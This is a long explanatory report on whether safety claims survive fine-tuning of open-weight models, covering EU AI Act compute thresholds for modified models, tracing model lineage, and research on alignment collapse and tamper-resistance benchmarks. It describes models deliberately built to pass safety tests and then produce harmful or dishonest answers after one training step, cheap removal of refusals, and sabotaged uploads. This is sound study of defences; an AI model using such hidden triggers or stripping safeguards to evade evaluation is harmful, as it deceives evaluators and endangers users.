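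This test combines behaviour with role, and sometimes a change in role is enough on its own. A company that licenses a general-purpose chatbot system and builds a recruiting tool on it becomes the provider of a high-risk system without changing any of the model's weights. Behaviour can also change while the role stays the same. Schnurr describes a hospital where one system's risk scores feed another system that monitors patients after surgery. A routine update to the scoring system could make the monitoring system less accurate, even though nobody has changed the monitoring system itself.

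The altered 8-billion-parameter model mostly falls outside these rules. Schnurr points out that general-purpose systems usually have no initial conformity assessment to compare a change with, and the high-risk rules are not yet in force. The EU postponed them this year. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), they will apply to uses such as employment and law enforcement from 2 December 2027, and to safety components in regulated products from 2 August 2028. High-risk systems already in service by then will come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, so whether an updated system counts as the same system may make a large financial difference to its operator. In June 2026 the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on what "substantial modification" means.

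### The one-third rule

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) cover "downstream modifiers", people other than the original provider who change a model. Under the guidelines, a downstream modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The "indicative criterion" for a significant difference is that the modification took more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

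The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the European Commission bases its enforcement on them, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models. The Commission's *General FAQ* says that those who modify a model become providers only in "exceptional circumstances", when they exceed the one-third threshold, but that each case needs its own assessment.

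To see where the line falls, use the standard estimate that training takes about 6 arithmetic operations per parameter per token:

- Original training: 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 7.2 × 10²³ operations
- One third of that: 2.4 × 10²³ operations
- Fine-tuning on a million tokens: 6 × 8 billion × 1 million ≈ 4.8 × 10¹⁶ operations

Under the rule, a modifier would have to train this model on five trillion tokens to become its provider. The threshold can be stated in tokens because the number of parameters cancels out when the same model is trained further. The fine-tuning run that removed the refusals was too small to count by a factor of five million.

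Drawing the line elsewhere makes little difference. If a modifier can't find out or estimate the original compute, the guidelines set the line at a third of 10²⁵ operations if the original model poses systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ otherwise. The first figure comes from the Act, and the second is the guidelines' own indicative threshold for a general-purpose model. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, suggested 15% of the original compute for a different purpose, which was to decide when fine-tuning should count towards the reporting threshold in a US executive order that has since been revoked.

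| Where the line is | Operations for this model | Multiple of the million-token run |
|---|---|---|
| One third of original compute | 2.4 × 10²³ | 5 million |
| 15% of original compute | 1.1 × 10²³ | 2.25 million |
| Fallback when original compute is unknown | 3.3 × 10²² | 700,000 |

Lowering the Commission's threshold would not solve the problem. Even if the threshold were a million times lower, at five million tokens, the run that removed the refusals would still fall below it, while a firm that trained the model on a modest archive of its own manuals would exceed it. Compute measures how much training somebody did, not what the training changed, and refusals can be changed with little training. Some changes need no training at all, such as editing the refusal pattern out of the weights.

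The opposite error is also possible. A company could become a provider by training the model on six trillion tokens of Finnish and medical text, even if it took care to preserve the model's refusals.

The Commission expected a modification above the line to use a lot of data and to change the model's properties enough to justify new documentation. It did not design the rule to detect lost refusals. Pistillo and Villalobos give a reason to look at large amounts of compute when the concern is capability. They write that fine-tuning mostly modulates a model's general abilities, and that the gain in performance became statistically significant, at about 2%, only when fine-tuning reached 14.4% of the original compute. A low line would also be expensive for small developers. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) cites estimates that complying with the Act could cost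 as much as €400,000 for some systems and models, which is more than most hobbyists could afford.

A modification could still meet the Commission's standard while falling below its compute figure. Removing the refusals from a very capable model could plausibly make a significant difference to systemic risk, which is one of the three grounds in the guidelines, and a lawyer could argue that the "indicative" compute figure doesn't settle the matter. However, the Act defines systemic risk as specific to a model's high-impact capabilities, and the Commission won't accept a provider's safeguards as a reason to exempt a model from the systemic-risk category. It follows that removing a model's refusals doesn't put it in that category.

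Yew and colleagues describe how companies can get around a rule that depends on how something was made rather than what it does. After the EU began regulating genetically modified crops, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to produce crops with similar qualities that were not legally "genetically modified". A developer who wanted to sell a model without refusals could get around a similar rule with less ingenuity.

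### Does a budget-indexed claim need an answer?

Whether a modified model is still the same system mostly doesn't matter to a budget-indexed claim. Such a claim about a checkpoint M covers every usable checkpoint that somebody could make from M within the budget B. To challenge the claim, an evaluator makes one of those checkpoints and tests it. In the same way, a doctor can tell a couple that none of their children will inherit a certain disease without having a view on whether children are the same people as their parents.

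This also answers the developer's defence, "That's a different model", at least as a reply to a budget-indexed claim. The defence may be true, but the claim already covers different models that can easily be made from M.

The philosopher Derek Parfit held a similar view of imaginary cases in which one person divides into two. He argued that once we know how each of the two is connected to the original, there is nothing more worth knowing about which of them is the original. For a checkpoint, the useful facts are what somebody did to the weights, what resources that took, and how the resulting model behaves.

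The word "modification" can bring back the question of identity, however. Somebody could delete M's weights and paste in those of an uncensored model downloaded from the internet, which takes a few minutes and no training. If that counts as modifying M, then every open-weight model fails at a budget of one file copy. It is better to treat other people's trained weights as a resource, like data or compute, and to say in B whether the modifier may use them. This avoids a dispute over whether the result is still M. Merging M with another model, or training a fresh model on M's answers, can be handled the same way, though the accounting needs care.

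The claim does have to specify its starting point, M, as one exact set of weights. The name "GPT-4o" isn't enough, because it has covered several checkpoints. Once M is specified, the evaluator can ignore the other three criteria.

### Who answers for the altered copy

A court can't leave the question of identity open, as Parfit does, because it has to decide who is liable. If the altered model helps somebody commit a crime, those who could be liable include the developer who trained the original, the person who fine-tuned it, the site that hosts it and the user. To decide whether the developer's duties extend to the altered model, the court has to decide whether it is still legally the developer's model.

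The Commission's answer depends partly on who retrained the model. It treats a model as beginning with its large pre-training run, the main stage that builds its general abilities. The model remains the same model after any later changes that the provider makes or has made on its behalf. A developer that retrained its own model on the million tokens would therefore still have the same model, and would have to update the documentation. If a stranger did the same retraining and produced identical weights, the Commission says that "different considerations apply". When a customer fine-tunes a closed model through a company's service, it may be unclear which of them made the change, and the Commission suggests that control of the weights may be an important factor.

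Deciding whether a model is new by who modified it makes sense as a way of assigning duties, but it fails as metaphysics, because two files with the same contents can't be different things just because different people made them. Sun and colleagues argue that the boundary between a model and a system matters only as a way to ensure that some identifiable party bears each obligation. The same could be said of the boundary between an old model and a new one.

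By that standard, the one-third rule works badly in the example. The stranger is far below the threshold and has none of a provider's duties. Training the developer's 8-billion-parameter model took less than a tenth of the 10²⁵ operations at which the Act presumes systemic risk, so the developer has no duty under the systemic-risk provisions to assess and reduce such risk unless the Commission designates the model separately. The Act's rules for general-purpose models therefore make nobody responsible for checking what the altered copy will do, although other laws may apply.

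For the largest models, the guidelines can be read as placing a stricter requirement on the original provider. The Commission justifies placing duties on those who make large modifications by saying that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such changes will affect systemic risk. It seems to follow that the provider can be expected to foresee the effects of smaller ones. If so, the Commission has in effect set these providers a modification budget equal to a third of the original training compute. The Commission doesn't say this, and a provider would surely contest it. A third of 10²⁵ operations is about 70 million times the million-token run above, and nobody could promise that refusals would survive that much training.

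California's vetoed bill SB 1047 relied more openly on descent. As Pistillo and Villalobos describe it, the bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million. Someone who fine-tuned one of these with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have made a new covered model. A copy that was unmodified, or fine-tuned with less compute, would have been a "covered model derivative". Fine-tuning below the threshold would therefore have left the legal tie to the original in place, which would probably suit a victim of an altered model much better than it would suit the original's developer.

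Some rules avoid the question by looking at conduct. In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app, of producing obscene material. Sun and colleagues report that the court found fault with what the developers had built around the underlying model, not with the model itself. The EU's new ban on systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent also looks at conduct. It forbids providers to market a system made for that purpose, or one that lacks reasonable measures to prevent it. Providers have until 2 December 2026 to comply. The law firm Mayer Brown mentions no compute threshold in its account of the ban, and the ban does not seem to need one.

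### Tracing a copy to its parent

Rules that depend on which model another was derived from are useful only if someone can establish that origin, and people who upload altered models don't always disclose it. The weights provide evidence. Training starts from random numbers, and models trained from different random numbers end up with weights that don't match, even if the models behave alike. A fine-tuned copy starts from its parent's finished weights, and a short fine-tuning run changes them only slightly.

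An investigator can turn this into a statistical test. The internal units of a neural network have no natural order, so shuffling them consistently gives a model that works identically but has its weights in different places. Two unrelated models should match each other no better than they match shuffled versions of each other. If they match far better than that, the match is unlikely to be chance, and they probably share an ancestor. Casper and colleagues cite two groups that have developed tests of whether models were trained independently, and another that reconstructed family trees from weights alone. Such a test should easily identify the million-token model's parent, but it would not show that the model's refusals are missing.

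Developers can also plant a watermark, a signature in a model's weights or behaviour, to identify the model later. Casper and colleagues report that watermarks in a model's output can become undetectable after common changes such as fine-tuning, merging or rounding the weights.

Checking whether one model descends from another takes little compute, which would help a court. Mapping all of Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons with current methods. These methods also work poorly on models merged from several parents and on distilled models. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on an old one's outputs and may use a different architecture, which leaves no matching weights to compare. The methods also aren't designed to withstand deliberate attempts to hide a model's origins, so a liability rule based on descent would work best against people who hadn't tried to hide them.

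## Can tests of an unmodified model show what it will do after an update?

People deciding whether to release a model want to know how it will behave after others train it further, but they usually have only test scores for the unmodified model. In *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) proved that such scores can't show how a model will behave after further training, no matter how many questions the tester asks it. They also built language models that pass standard tests and then misbehave after a single step of training on harmless data.

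### Alignment before and after one training step

The proof starts from a list of forbidden pairs, each consisting of an input and an output that the model must not give for it, such as a request for help building a bomb and instructions for building one. A model is *statically aligned* if, with its weights unchanged, it never produces the forbidden output for any input on the list.

The second definition adds an update. To train a model on a dataset V, a developer measures the model's error on V, called L, and computes the gradient of L, which is the direction of change in the weights θ that would raise the error fastest. The developer then moves the weights the opposite way:

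θ(new) = θ − α × (gradient of L on V)

The step size α determines how far the weights move. A model is *robust to V* if it remains aligned after one such step, whatever the value of α.

Fine-tuning normally takes many steps, so robustness to one step is a very modest requirement. Bakman and colleagues chose it as a minimum, arguing that a model that fails after one step can't stay aligned through several. Later steps could repair what the first one broke, so this isn't strictly true, but testing one step is a reasonable place to start.

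### A model with two weights

Two models can give the same answers and still respond differently to training. A model with only two weights is enough to show this:

f(x) = w2 × w1 × x

Model A has w1 = 1 and w2 = 1, while Model B has w1 = 10 and w2 = 0.1. Both return x for every x, so no one could tell them apart by asking them questions.

Now train each model for one step of size 0.01 on a single example, with input 1 and target 0, taking half the squared error as L. Both models return 1 at that input, so both start with the same error. The gradient for each weight works out as the other weight, which gives:

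- new w1 = w1 − 0.01 × w2
- new w2 = w2 − 0.01 × w1

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights before the step | 1 and 1 | 10 and 0.1 |
| Output at input 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Weights after the step | 0.99 and 0.99 | 9.999 and 0 |
| Output at input 1 | 0.98 | 0 |

Model B collapses because its large first weight causes a large change in its small second weight. For any pair of weights whose product is 1, the output after the step is 1.0001 − 0.01 × (w1² + w2²). Someone who sees only the outputs can work out the product of the weights but not the sum of their squares, which is 2 for A and about 100 for B. A more lopsided pair, 20 and 0.05, would give an output of about −3 after the step.

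The words "whatever the value of α" also cause a problem in this example. Suppose 0 is the forbidden output. With a step size of 1, both of A's weights fall to zero and A returns 0 as well, so by the definition A is no more robust than B. The two models differ in robustness only if somebody limits the step size. Bakman and colleagues defend the broad definition by arguing that a large step may make a model less useful but shouldn't teach it behaviour it previously avoided. Their proof works for any single step size fixed in advance, so it still applies when a modification budget limits how hard somebody may train.

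### What the theorems establish

The same trick works in a real network, where the weights form large matrices. Bakman and colleagues split the network's last linear layer into two, W1 followed by W2. They multiply W1 by an invertible matrix and W2 by that matrix's inverse. The two changes cancel out, as 10 and 0.1 do in model B, so the network's outputs stay the same for every input, but its gradients change. For a given forbidden pair, they can choose the matrix so that one step on V makes the network produce exactly that forbidden output.

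The two-weight model can only end up at 0.98 or below, but in a network with at least two hidden units, the right matrix can move the output to any value.

The proof requires the model to make some error on V, because otherwise the gradient is zero and the weights don't change. In the network's internal representation, the forbidden input also can't be at right angles to a weighted sum of the training examples. These conditions are mild, and V need not contain anything harmful or related to the forbidden pair. The written proof covers squared error, a numerical output, and updates to only the final two layers. Bakman and colleagues say the construction extends to many other measures of error.

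The first theorem is that static alignment doesn't imply robustness, and that no amount of black-box evaluation of the unmodified model can certify robustness. A robust model has a fragile twin that gives the same answer to every question. An evaluator who sees only the answers must certify both or neither, however many questions they ask.

The second theorem concerns how much misbehaviour can stay hidden, measured by the number of forbidden pairs the model produces after the step, regardless of how bad each one is. In their short summary of the work, Bakman and colleagues say that one update can release up to one fewer pair than the number of units in the hidden layer, so a layer of 4,096 units could hide 4,095 pairs. Each forbidden pair adds one equation that the matrix must satisfy, and each extra unit adds an unknown, so the number of pairs that can be hidden grows in proportion to the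 surplus parameters.

These results rule out certification, which is a high standard, but test scores can still be evidence. If fragile twins are rare among the models people make, a good score should raise our confidence somewhat. The theorems also apply only to questions asked before the update. Someone who carries out the update and then questions the new model can learn what that update does without looking at the weights.

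### Language models with a hair trigger

Bakman and colleagues tested whether real language models can be this fragile by training versions of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 to behave well before an update and misbehave after it. The update was one step of size 0.0001 on 32 examples from Alpaca, a public dataset of ordinary instructions and answers.

They did this separately for three kinds of behaviour:

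- **Harmful requests.** They used three test sets, Aegis2.0, AdvBench and HarmfulQA, and a classifier called Llama-Guard judged whether each answer was safe.
- **Honesty.** They asked trivia questions from TriviaQA and real search queries from Natural Questions, and another language model marked the answers.
- **Privacy.** They used TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors, and treated some of the authors' details as private information that the model should have forgotten.

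| Test | Fragile Llama, before → after | Fragile Mistral, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Safe answers, Aegis2.0 | 92.9% → 54.3% | 95.4% → 54.2% |
| Safe answers, AdvBench | 95.4% → 8.5% | 94.8% → 4.4% |
| Safe answers, HarmfulQA | 94.7% → 42.7% | 97.5% → 46.0% |
| Correct answers, TriviaQA | 54.9% → 6.2% | 61.4% → 12.6% |
| Correct answers, Natural Questions | 46.9% → 13.4% | 38.5% → 19.0% |
| Private details revealed (score from 0 to 1) | 0 → 1 | 0 → 1 |

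The original models hardly changed after the same update. The largest drop was on AdvBench, where Mistral's share of safe answers fell from 85.2% to 80.9%. Before the update, the fragile version of Mistral had scored higher on that test than the original.

The updated model's answers suggest that the fall in correct answers was not simply a result of the update damaging the model. In examples from a forum post about the work, *LLM Misalignment Can be One Gradient Step Away*, the updated model denied being an AI and claimed that a person who has five apples and gives away two has seven left. In the privacy experiment, the fragile Llama's score on questions about real authors stayed at about 0.95 while the model revealed everything it was supposed to have forgotten.

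Updates other than the one used in training also triggered the misbehaviour. A different set of Alpaca examples triggered it in both models. Examples from Dolly, another dataset of general instructions, mostly did too, although the fragile Llama stayed honest after that update. School mathematics problems had little effect at the original step size, and the fragile Llama still answered safely on 92.3% of AdvBench. But a version of Llama built for a step ten times larger failed after training on mathematics. A second judge scored its AdvBench answers at 4.85 on a scale where 1 is safe and 5 is fully harmful, compared with 1.08 for the ordinary Llama after the same step.

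Bakman and colleagues also tried a step ten times smaller than the original, but the method failed, and the models they produced already gave many unsafe answers before the update. The two-weight model illustrates one possible reason small steps are harder to exploit. To reach 0 with a step of 0.0001, its weights would have to be about 100 and 0.01, much more lopsided than in model B.

Further training didn't fully undo the damage. The fragile Llama gave safe answers to 18.5% of AdvBench prompts after 200 steps on the original Alpaca examples, and to 31.7% after 200 steps on different Alpaca examples. Both rates are higher than after one step but far below the 95.4% it started with.

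To test the second theorem, they trained Llama to hide random sequences that it would produce only after an update. They varied the number of trainable parameters with LoRA adapters of four sizes. The number of sequences the model could hide grew roughly in proportion to adapter size. They describe this as hidden misbehaviour growing with "model scale", but they varied only the weights added to one 3-billion-parameter model. The experiment supports the link with trainable parameters but does not show whether a 300-billion-parameter model can hide a hundred times as much.

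### Would ordinary training produce such a model?

Bakman and colleagues made these models fragile on purpose, and they don't claim that ordinary training does the same. The forum post calls the theorems "existence results" and says harmless training is unlikely to produce such extreme cases. The work is most worrying for people who use models from a source they don't trust. Somebody could upload a sabotaged model that passes every test, then wait for users to fine-tune it. Bakman and colleagues note that Gloaguen and others had already studied this attack.

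The twins in the proof behave identically on every input, but the fragile language models in the experiments only score about as well as the originals. A thorough enough set of questions might therefore distinguish the two. Bakman and colleagues reply that a saboteur could make the model pass any fixed benchmark by adding it to the training data. That reply is weaker for questions the saboteur has never seen, but keeping the questions secret may not help much, because the fragile models passed AdvBench and HarmfulQA before the update without having trained on them.

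Milder forms of the problem arise without sabotage. In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) trained models on safe answers for varying numbers of steps, then on unsafe answers until their safety scores returned to near their starting levels. When they retrained the models on the safe answers, those that had originally received more safety training relearned faster, even though all the models had about the same scores before retraining. Similarly, models that had been misaligned and then corrected became misaligned again within a few steps of bad training.

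In another experiment, some models learned refusals from a fixed template and others learned from more varied refusals. Among models with the same safety score, those trained on the template lost their safety faster. An ordinary choice about training data can thus affect how long refusals last.

Huang and colleagues explain these results with two forces. The driving force comes from the new training data, and the rebound force comes from the model's current state and pushes it back from where earlier training took it. The rebound is stronger when the model's aligned answers are concentrated on a few wordings. The derivation assumes that training on one example affects the model's other answers in roughly the same way throughout fine-tuning. It covers only supervised fine-tuning on limited data, where a model learns to imitate example answers. Because Huang and colleagues can't measure the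 two forces directly in a large model, they present the experiments as consistent with the theory, not as a direct test of it. Their warning to developers not to audit alignment by behaviour alone doesn't depend on the theory.

This suggests that an evaluator should ask for a model's training history as well as its scores. But the history is only as reliable as the person who supplies it, and someone who sabotaged a model would presumably leave that out.

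### What access to the weights could add

Anyone who can read the weights of models A and B can calculate exactly what one training step will do to them. A large language model is too complicated for such a simple calculation, so researchers have looked for measurements of the weights that predict how easily a model will lose its refusals.

One approach is to change the weights at random and see whether the model still refuses harmful requests. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this to four open-weight models in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*. They found that small changes left refusals intact but that safety dropped abruptly beyond a certain size of change, a pattern they call a "safety basin". Their VISAGE score averages how safe a model remains across many random changes. Before any change, all four models complied with 2.5% or fewer of the harmful requests in AdvBench, yet their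 VISAGE scores differed, with Llama 3 scoring highest and Vicuna lowest. Peng and colleagues report that models with higher scores were safer after fine-tuning.

However, VISAGE would not distinguish model A from model B, because Peng and colleagues scale each random change to the size of the layer it affects, so that models with different scales are comparable. A 1% change in each weight has the same effect on A's output as on B's. But adding the same amount of noise to every weight makes B's output vary about seven times as much as A's. Scaling the changes is sensible for comparing ordinary models, but it can hide B's fragility, so access to the weights helps only if the evaluator chooses the right measure.

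Random changes are also a poor imitation of training, which moves the weights in a particular direction. Chen, Wei and colleagues compared random changes with training in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025). For Qwen2.5-7B, they established with 99% confidence that more than 90% of random directions left its safety on AdvBench unchanged at a given level of noise. But a very small move in the worst direction they found destroyed all the abilities they tested. The effects of fine-tuning fell between these extremes. The developer's own further training had much the same effect as random noise, training on Alpaca did more damage, and ten steps on harmful examples destroyed the model's safety but left its other abilities intact.

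Chen and colleagues also found that basins widen as models grow. This is compatible with the theorem that more surplus parameters can hide more misbehaviour, because a larger model has more directions that do no harm and also more room for a few that do a great deal of harm.

They also derived a guarantee that covers every possible fine-tuning run, including hostile ones, as long as the weights don't move too far. Let p be the model's average safety score when somebody adds random noise of size σ to each weight, and let d be the distance that fine-tuning moves the weights, meaning the square root of the sum of the squared changes. After fine-tuning, the average score under the same noise is at least

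Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is the kind of result that a budget-indexed claim needs, because it limits the harm from modifications that nobody has tried.

But the guaranteed distance is tiny. For Qwen2.5-7B, Chen and colleagues give p as at least 0.9 with σ = 0.003, so the guaranteed score falls to 0.5 once d reaches about 0.0038. Random noise with that σ on roughly 7 billion weights moves the model a distance of about 250, so the model stays safe under random changes more than 60,000 times as large as the deliberate ones the guarantee covers. Chen and colleagues call the guarantee loose. It also applies to a model that adds fresh noise to its weights before answering, which isn't how people normally run one. And it measures the budget as a distance, and it is hard to tell from that how much money or data an attacker would need.

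### Why harmless training might reach the refusals

Another group of researchers has tried to work out why fine-tuning so often finds the harmful directions. If a model's refusals depend on only a few directions among billions, training on mathematics ought to miss them. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that it misses them only at first. They describe three conditions that together make a model unstable:

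1. Its alignment depends on a small number of directions, and moving along them does a lot of damage.
2. The new training initially points almost entirely away from those directions.
3. The path of training curves, and the curve leads back into them.

Under these conditions, the distance moved in the sensitive directions grows with the square of training time. The damage grows with the square of that distance, so it grows with at least the fourth power of training time. If it grows with exactly the fourth power, doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16, which could explain why refusals seem to hold for a while and then collapse.

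The mathematics covers only the early part of training and assumes that the original model is perfectly aligned, though Springer and colleagues say that weaker assumptions would be enough. Their main experiments tested whether alignment depends on only a few directions and whether they could use the weights to predict damage, but did not test the fourth-power law itself.

The prediction used an "overlap score", which measures how much a fine-tuning run has changed the weights in the sensitive directions. When all the weights of two small models were fine-tuned, the score mostly separated the datasets that made the models harmful from those that didn't. It missed one set of 100 Alpaca examples, which raised one model's harmfulness from 1.11 to 3.70 out of 5. With LoRA, the score showed no clear relationship with harm. Since the score is calculated from the change in the weights, an evaluator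 has to run the fine-tuning first, though the score could then save them from asking the new model harmful questions.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, give a partly different account, based on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They agree that refusals depend on few directions, but found that safety training makes those directions less sensitive, by a factor of about 100 in most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples restored the sensitivity, raising it 11-fold in part of the last layer. They conclude that the model still recognises harmful requests after such fine-tuning, but that the link between recognising them and refusing breaks. As evidence, they copied the last layer's internal activity from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, which recovered 96.9% of the original preference for refusing.

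If Guo and colleagues are right, an evaluator who measured sensitivity in the unmodified model could be falsely reassured, because much of that sensitivity appears only after fine-tuning begins. But part of the flattening may come from how they measured it. They used examples from the same dataset as the safety training, and a model's gradients tend to shrink on examples it has already learned.

### What a budget above zero requires

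Black-box evaluation is the right method when the modification budget is zero. For any larger budget, the evaluator has to modify the model and test the result, or inspect the weights.

Modifying the model is more practical today than inspecting its weights. If a modified version misbehaves, the claim is false, regardless of theory. If it behaves well, the evaluator has learned only about that update and perhaps similar ones. For example, an evaluator who tried only mathematics problems at the smaller step size would have passed the fragile Llama. Inspecting the weights could in principle cover updates that nobody has tried, but the existing guarantee covers only tiny changes, and the other measurements are only warning signs.

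Evaluators' options therefore depend on their access to the model. If they have the weights, they can use both methods. If they have a fine-tuning service, they can modify the model and question the result, but only in the ways the provider allows. If they can only question the model, they can't test a modification budget above zero.

The forum post raises the possibility of leaving models fragile and relying on separate safeguards, such as a filter that checks answers before users see them. An update to the model doesn't change the filter, so this approach could work well on a company's own server. The filter does little for an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads the weights can run them without it.

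## How would a safety claim with a budget be written?

A developer writing a budget-indexed safety claim has to specify which checkpoint it covers, what counts as safe, who is doing the fine-tuning, and with what resources. The developer also has to say whether the claim covers a model that fine-tuning has left unable to write a sentence. Without these details, nobody could check a claim such as "our model stays safe when people fine-tune it".

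### From a sentence to a formula

The answers fit into six items:

- M is the model, meaning one exact set of weights.
- h measures the behaviour. It might be the average harmfulness, from 0 to 1, of a model's answers to a fixed set of harmful requests.
- φ (phi) is the harm threshold.
- A is the set of permitted modifications, meaning the kinds of change that the claim covers, such as fine-tuning or direct edits to the weights.
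- B is the modification budget.
- The utility constraint consists of a measure of general ability, u, and the largest share of it, δ (delta), that a modified model may lose.

Write m(M) for the model that somebody gets by applying modification m to M. The worst harmfulness reachable within the budget is then

H(B) = the maximum of h(m(M)), over every m in A with cost(m) ≤ B and u(m(M)) ≥ (1 − δ) × u(M)

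and the budget-indexed claim is H(B) ≤ φ.

If the budget is zero, nobody can change the model, so H(0) is h(M), the ordinary score in a safety report. H never falls as B grows, because a person with a larger budget can still do everything that a smaller one allows. In a single training run, the model's harmfulness might peak after 500 steps and drop by step 5,000 because the model has started to produce nonsense. But anyone allowed 5,000 steps can stop at 500, so H(5,000) is at least as high as H(500).

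Loosening the utility constraint can't lower H either. When *TamperBench* let modified models lose 20% of their score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning instead of 10%, the worst harmfulness it found rose further. With no limit, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B scored 18% on the general test, down from 59%. A model in that state may comply with every harmful request and still be too damaged to help anyone carry one out. *TamperBench* acknowledges that a real attacker need not care about general ability.

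### The immunization conditions

Rosati and colleagues gave the first formal version of such a claim in 2024, in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*. They had argued that a model is unsafe if its safeguards are easy to remove, and they wanted to define a successful defence. They call a model "immunized" if it meets four conditions.

The first is resistance, which can be strong or weak. Resistance is strong if the model's harmfulness stays at or below φ after any number of harmful training steps, or, in the notation above, if H(B) ≤ φ for every B. It is weak if harmfulness eventually passes φ, but only after more steps than the attacker's budget allows, so that the inequality holds only up to some particular B. Weak resistance is therefore a budget-indexed claim, with the budget counted in training steps.

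Rosati and colleagues think researchers would have to establish strong resistance through theory rather than experiment, and point to cryptographic schemes that would prevent unauthorised changes to the weights. If Casper and colleagues are right that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, weak resistance is the only kind worth discussing for an ordinary open-weight model.

The second condition, stability, requires the defended model to be about as good at harmless tasks as the undefended one. It limits the damage the defender may do before release, unlike the utility constraint, which applies to the attacker's changes afterwards. A defence called TAR shows why a claim needs both. In *TamperBench*, it lowered the worst harmfulness of Llama 3 8B Instruct by 0.12, but the defended model scored about 0.18 on the general test before any attack, compared with about 0.45 for the original.

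The third condition is generalization. A defence built with one set of harmful examples should also resist training on a different set, because the defender won't have the attacker's data. In the easier version, both sets come from the same domain, such as toxic text. The harder version uses different domains, such as toxic text for the defence and answers to criminal questions for the attack.

The last condition is trainability, meaning that people can still fine-tune the model for harmless purposes in about the usual number of steps. Rosati and colleagues make it optional because a model that nobody can retrain is protected from harmful retraining. They include it because they expect that people with harmless projects would otherwise work hard to break the defence.

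They also offer two ways to set φ. The strict one uses the original model's score before any attack. The looser one requires only that the defended model end up less harmful than an undefended model after the same attack. They accept the looser one as a research goal but not as an actual defence.

A small demonstration by Rosati and colleagues shows how a defence can meet one condition without meeting another. They trained Llama 2 7B Chat to resist harmful fine-tuning, then fine-tuned it on 300 harmful questions and answers. After 75 steps, its harmfulness was 1.22 on a scale from 1 to 5, equal to the threshold they had taken from the original model. But by then it was answering in strings of disconnected words. That may suit the defender, since the attacker gets nothing usable, but the defence also seems to have prevented harmless fine-tuning. Making each training step slightly larger defeated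 the defence. Rosati and colleagues say that the experiment shows neither strong nor weak resistance.

### An invented example

Suppose a developer has a model with 8 billion parameters and sets the harm threshold at 0.10. An evaluator fine-tunes the model on one harmful dataset, using 32 examples of 500 tokens each per step, and tests it at four points. General ability never falls by more than 4%. The harmfulness scores here are invented.

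The costs in the table again assume 6 operations per parameter per token and a processor that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Wei's *The “Bubble” of Risk* puts the price of eight hours on an H100, a widely used AI processor, at less than $36, so the table uses $4.50 an hour.

| Training steps | Harmfulness | Tokens | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0 | $0 |
| 64 | 0.06 | 1 million | $0.15 |
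| 500 | 0.31 | 8 million | $1.20 |
| 5,000 | 0.84 | 80 million | $12 |

The developer may claim, "After 64 steps of fine-tuning on this dataset, with these settings, this checkpoint scored 0.06, below the threshold of 0.10, and kept at least 96% of its general ability." The evaluator may claim that 500 steps are enough to push the model over the threshold. Because H never falls as the budget grows, the evaluator's claim also applies to every larger budget of the same kind.

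The developer may not claim that the model withstands 499 steps, because it crossed the threshold somewhere between step 64 and step 500, or possibly crossed it earlier and then came back. The data don't support drawing a straight line between the two scores, which would put the crossing near step 134. Refusals may hold for a while and then collapse, as Springer and colleagues argue. Even "up to 64 steps" slightly overstates the result, since nobody tested the model at step 30.

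The developer also may not drop the words "on this dataset, with these settings" and say that the model withstands 64 steps of fine-tuning, because H(64) is a maximum over every permitted modification, including those nobody has thought of. The evaluator tried one modification and got 0.06, which shows only that H(64) is at least 0.06. Another dataset might give 0.50 in the same number of steps.

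A developer needs a proof to claim "no modification possible." If the claim is "no modification that we tried," readers need to know how hard the developer searched.

The answer also depends on the threshold. At 0.05 the same model fails after 64 steps, and at 0.35 it passes after 500. The dollar column may be more sobering than either result. The 64 steps in this example cost fifteen cents, so the claim that a model "resists 64 steps of adversarial training" is less reassuring than it sounds.

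### What goes into the budget

Researchers measure attacks in tokens, steps, compute or effort, and Casper and colleagues give this variety as one reason that results from different studies are hard to compare. Steps are easy to record, but one step may process four examples or four hundred, and may change the weights a little or a lot. Counting arithmetic operations avoids some of this problem. *Risk Under Pressure* uses this count because it doesn't depend on the hardware, but the count leaves out practical limits such as memory.

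Compute also matters after training has finished. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) separates "adaptation-time" compute, which an attacker uses to improve an AI agent beforehand, from "deployment-time" compute, which is used to run it. With eight H100-hours, the researchers raised an agent's success rate on hacking puzzles from a high-school competition by more than 40% over its starting level. The agent could retry, take more turns, revise its prompts after failing, redesign its workflow, or train on its own successes. Only the last method changes any weights, and revising the prompts showed the most potential. The study tested capability, not refusals, but a budget that counted only training would miss most of the improvement made in those eight hours.

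The data part of a budget must state both how much data is allowed and what kind. Ten harmful examples and ten thousand cooking recipes are different budgets, and neither includes the other. In *TamperBench*, a defence called Booster cut Qwen3-8B's harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 when the attack had at most 64 steps and only 2% of its data was harmful. Under the full-strength version of the attack, every defended model in the comparison had a harmfulness of at least 0.82. Booster could therefore support a claim about a customer whose dataset contains a few bad examples, but not one about a deliberate attacker.

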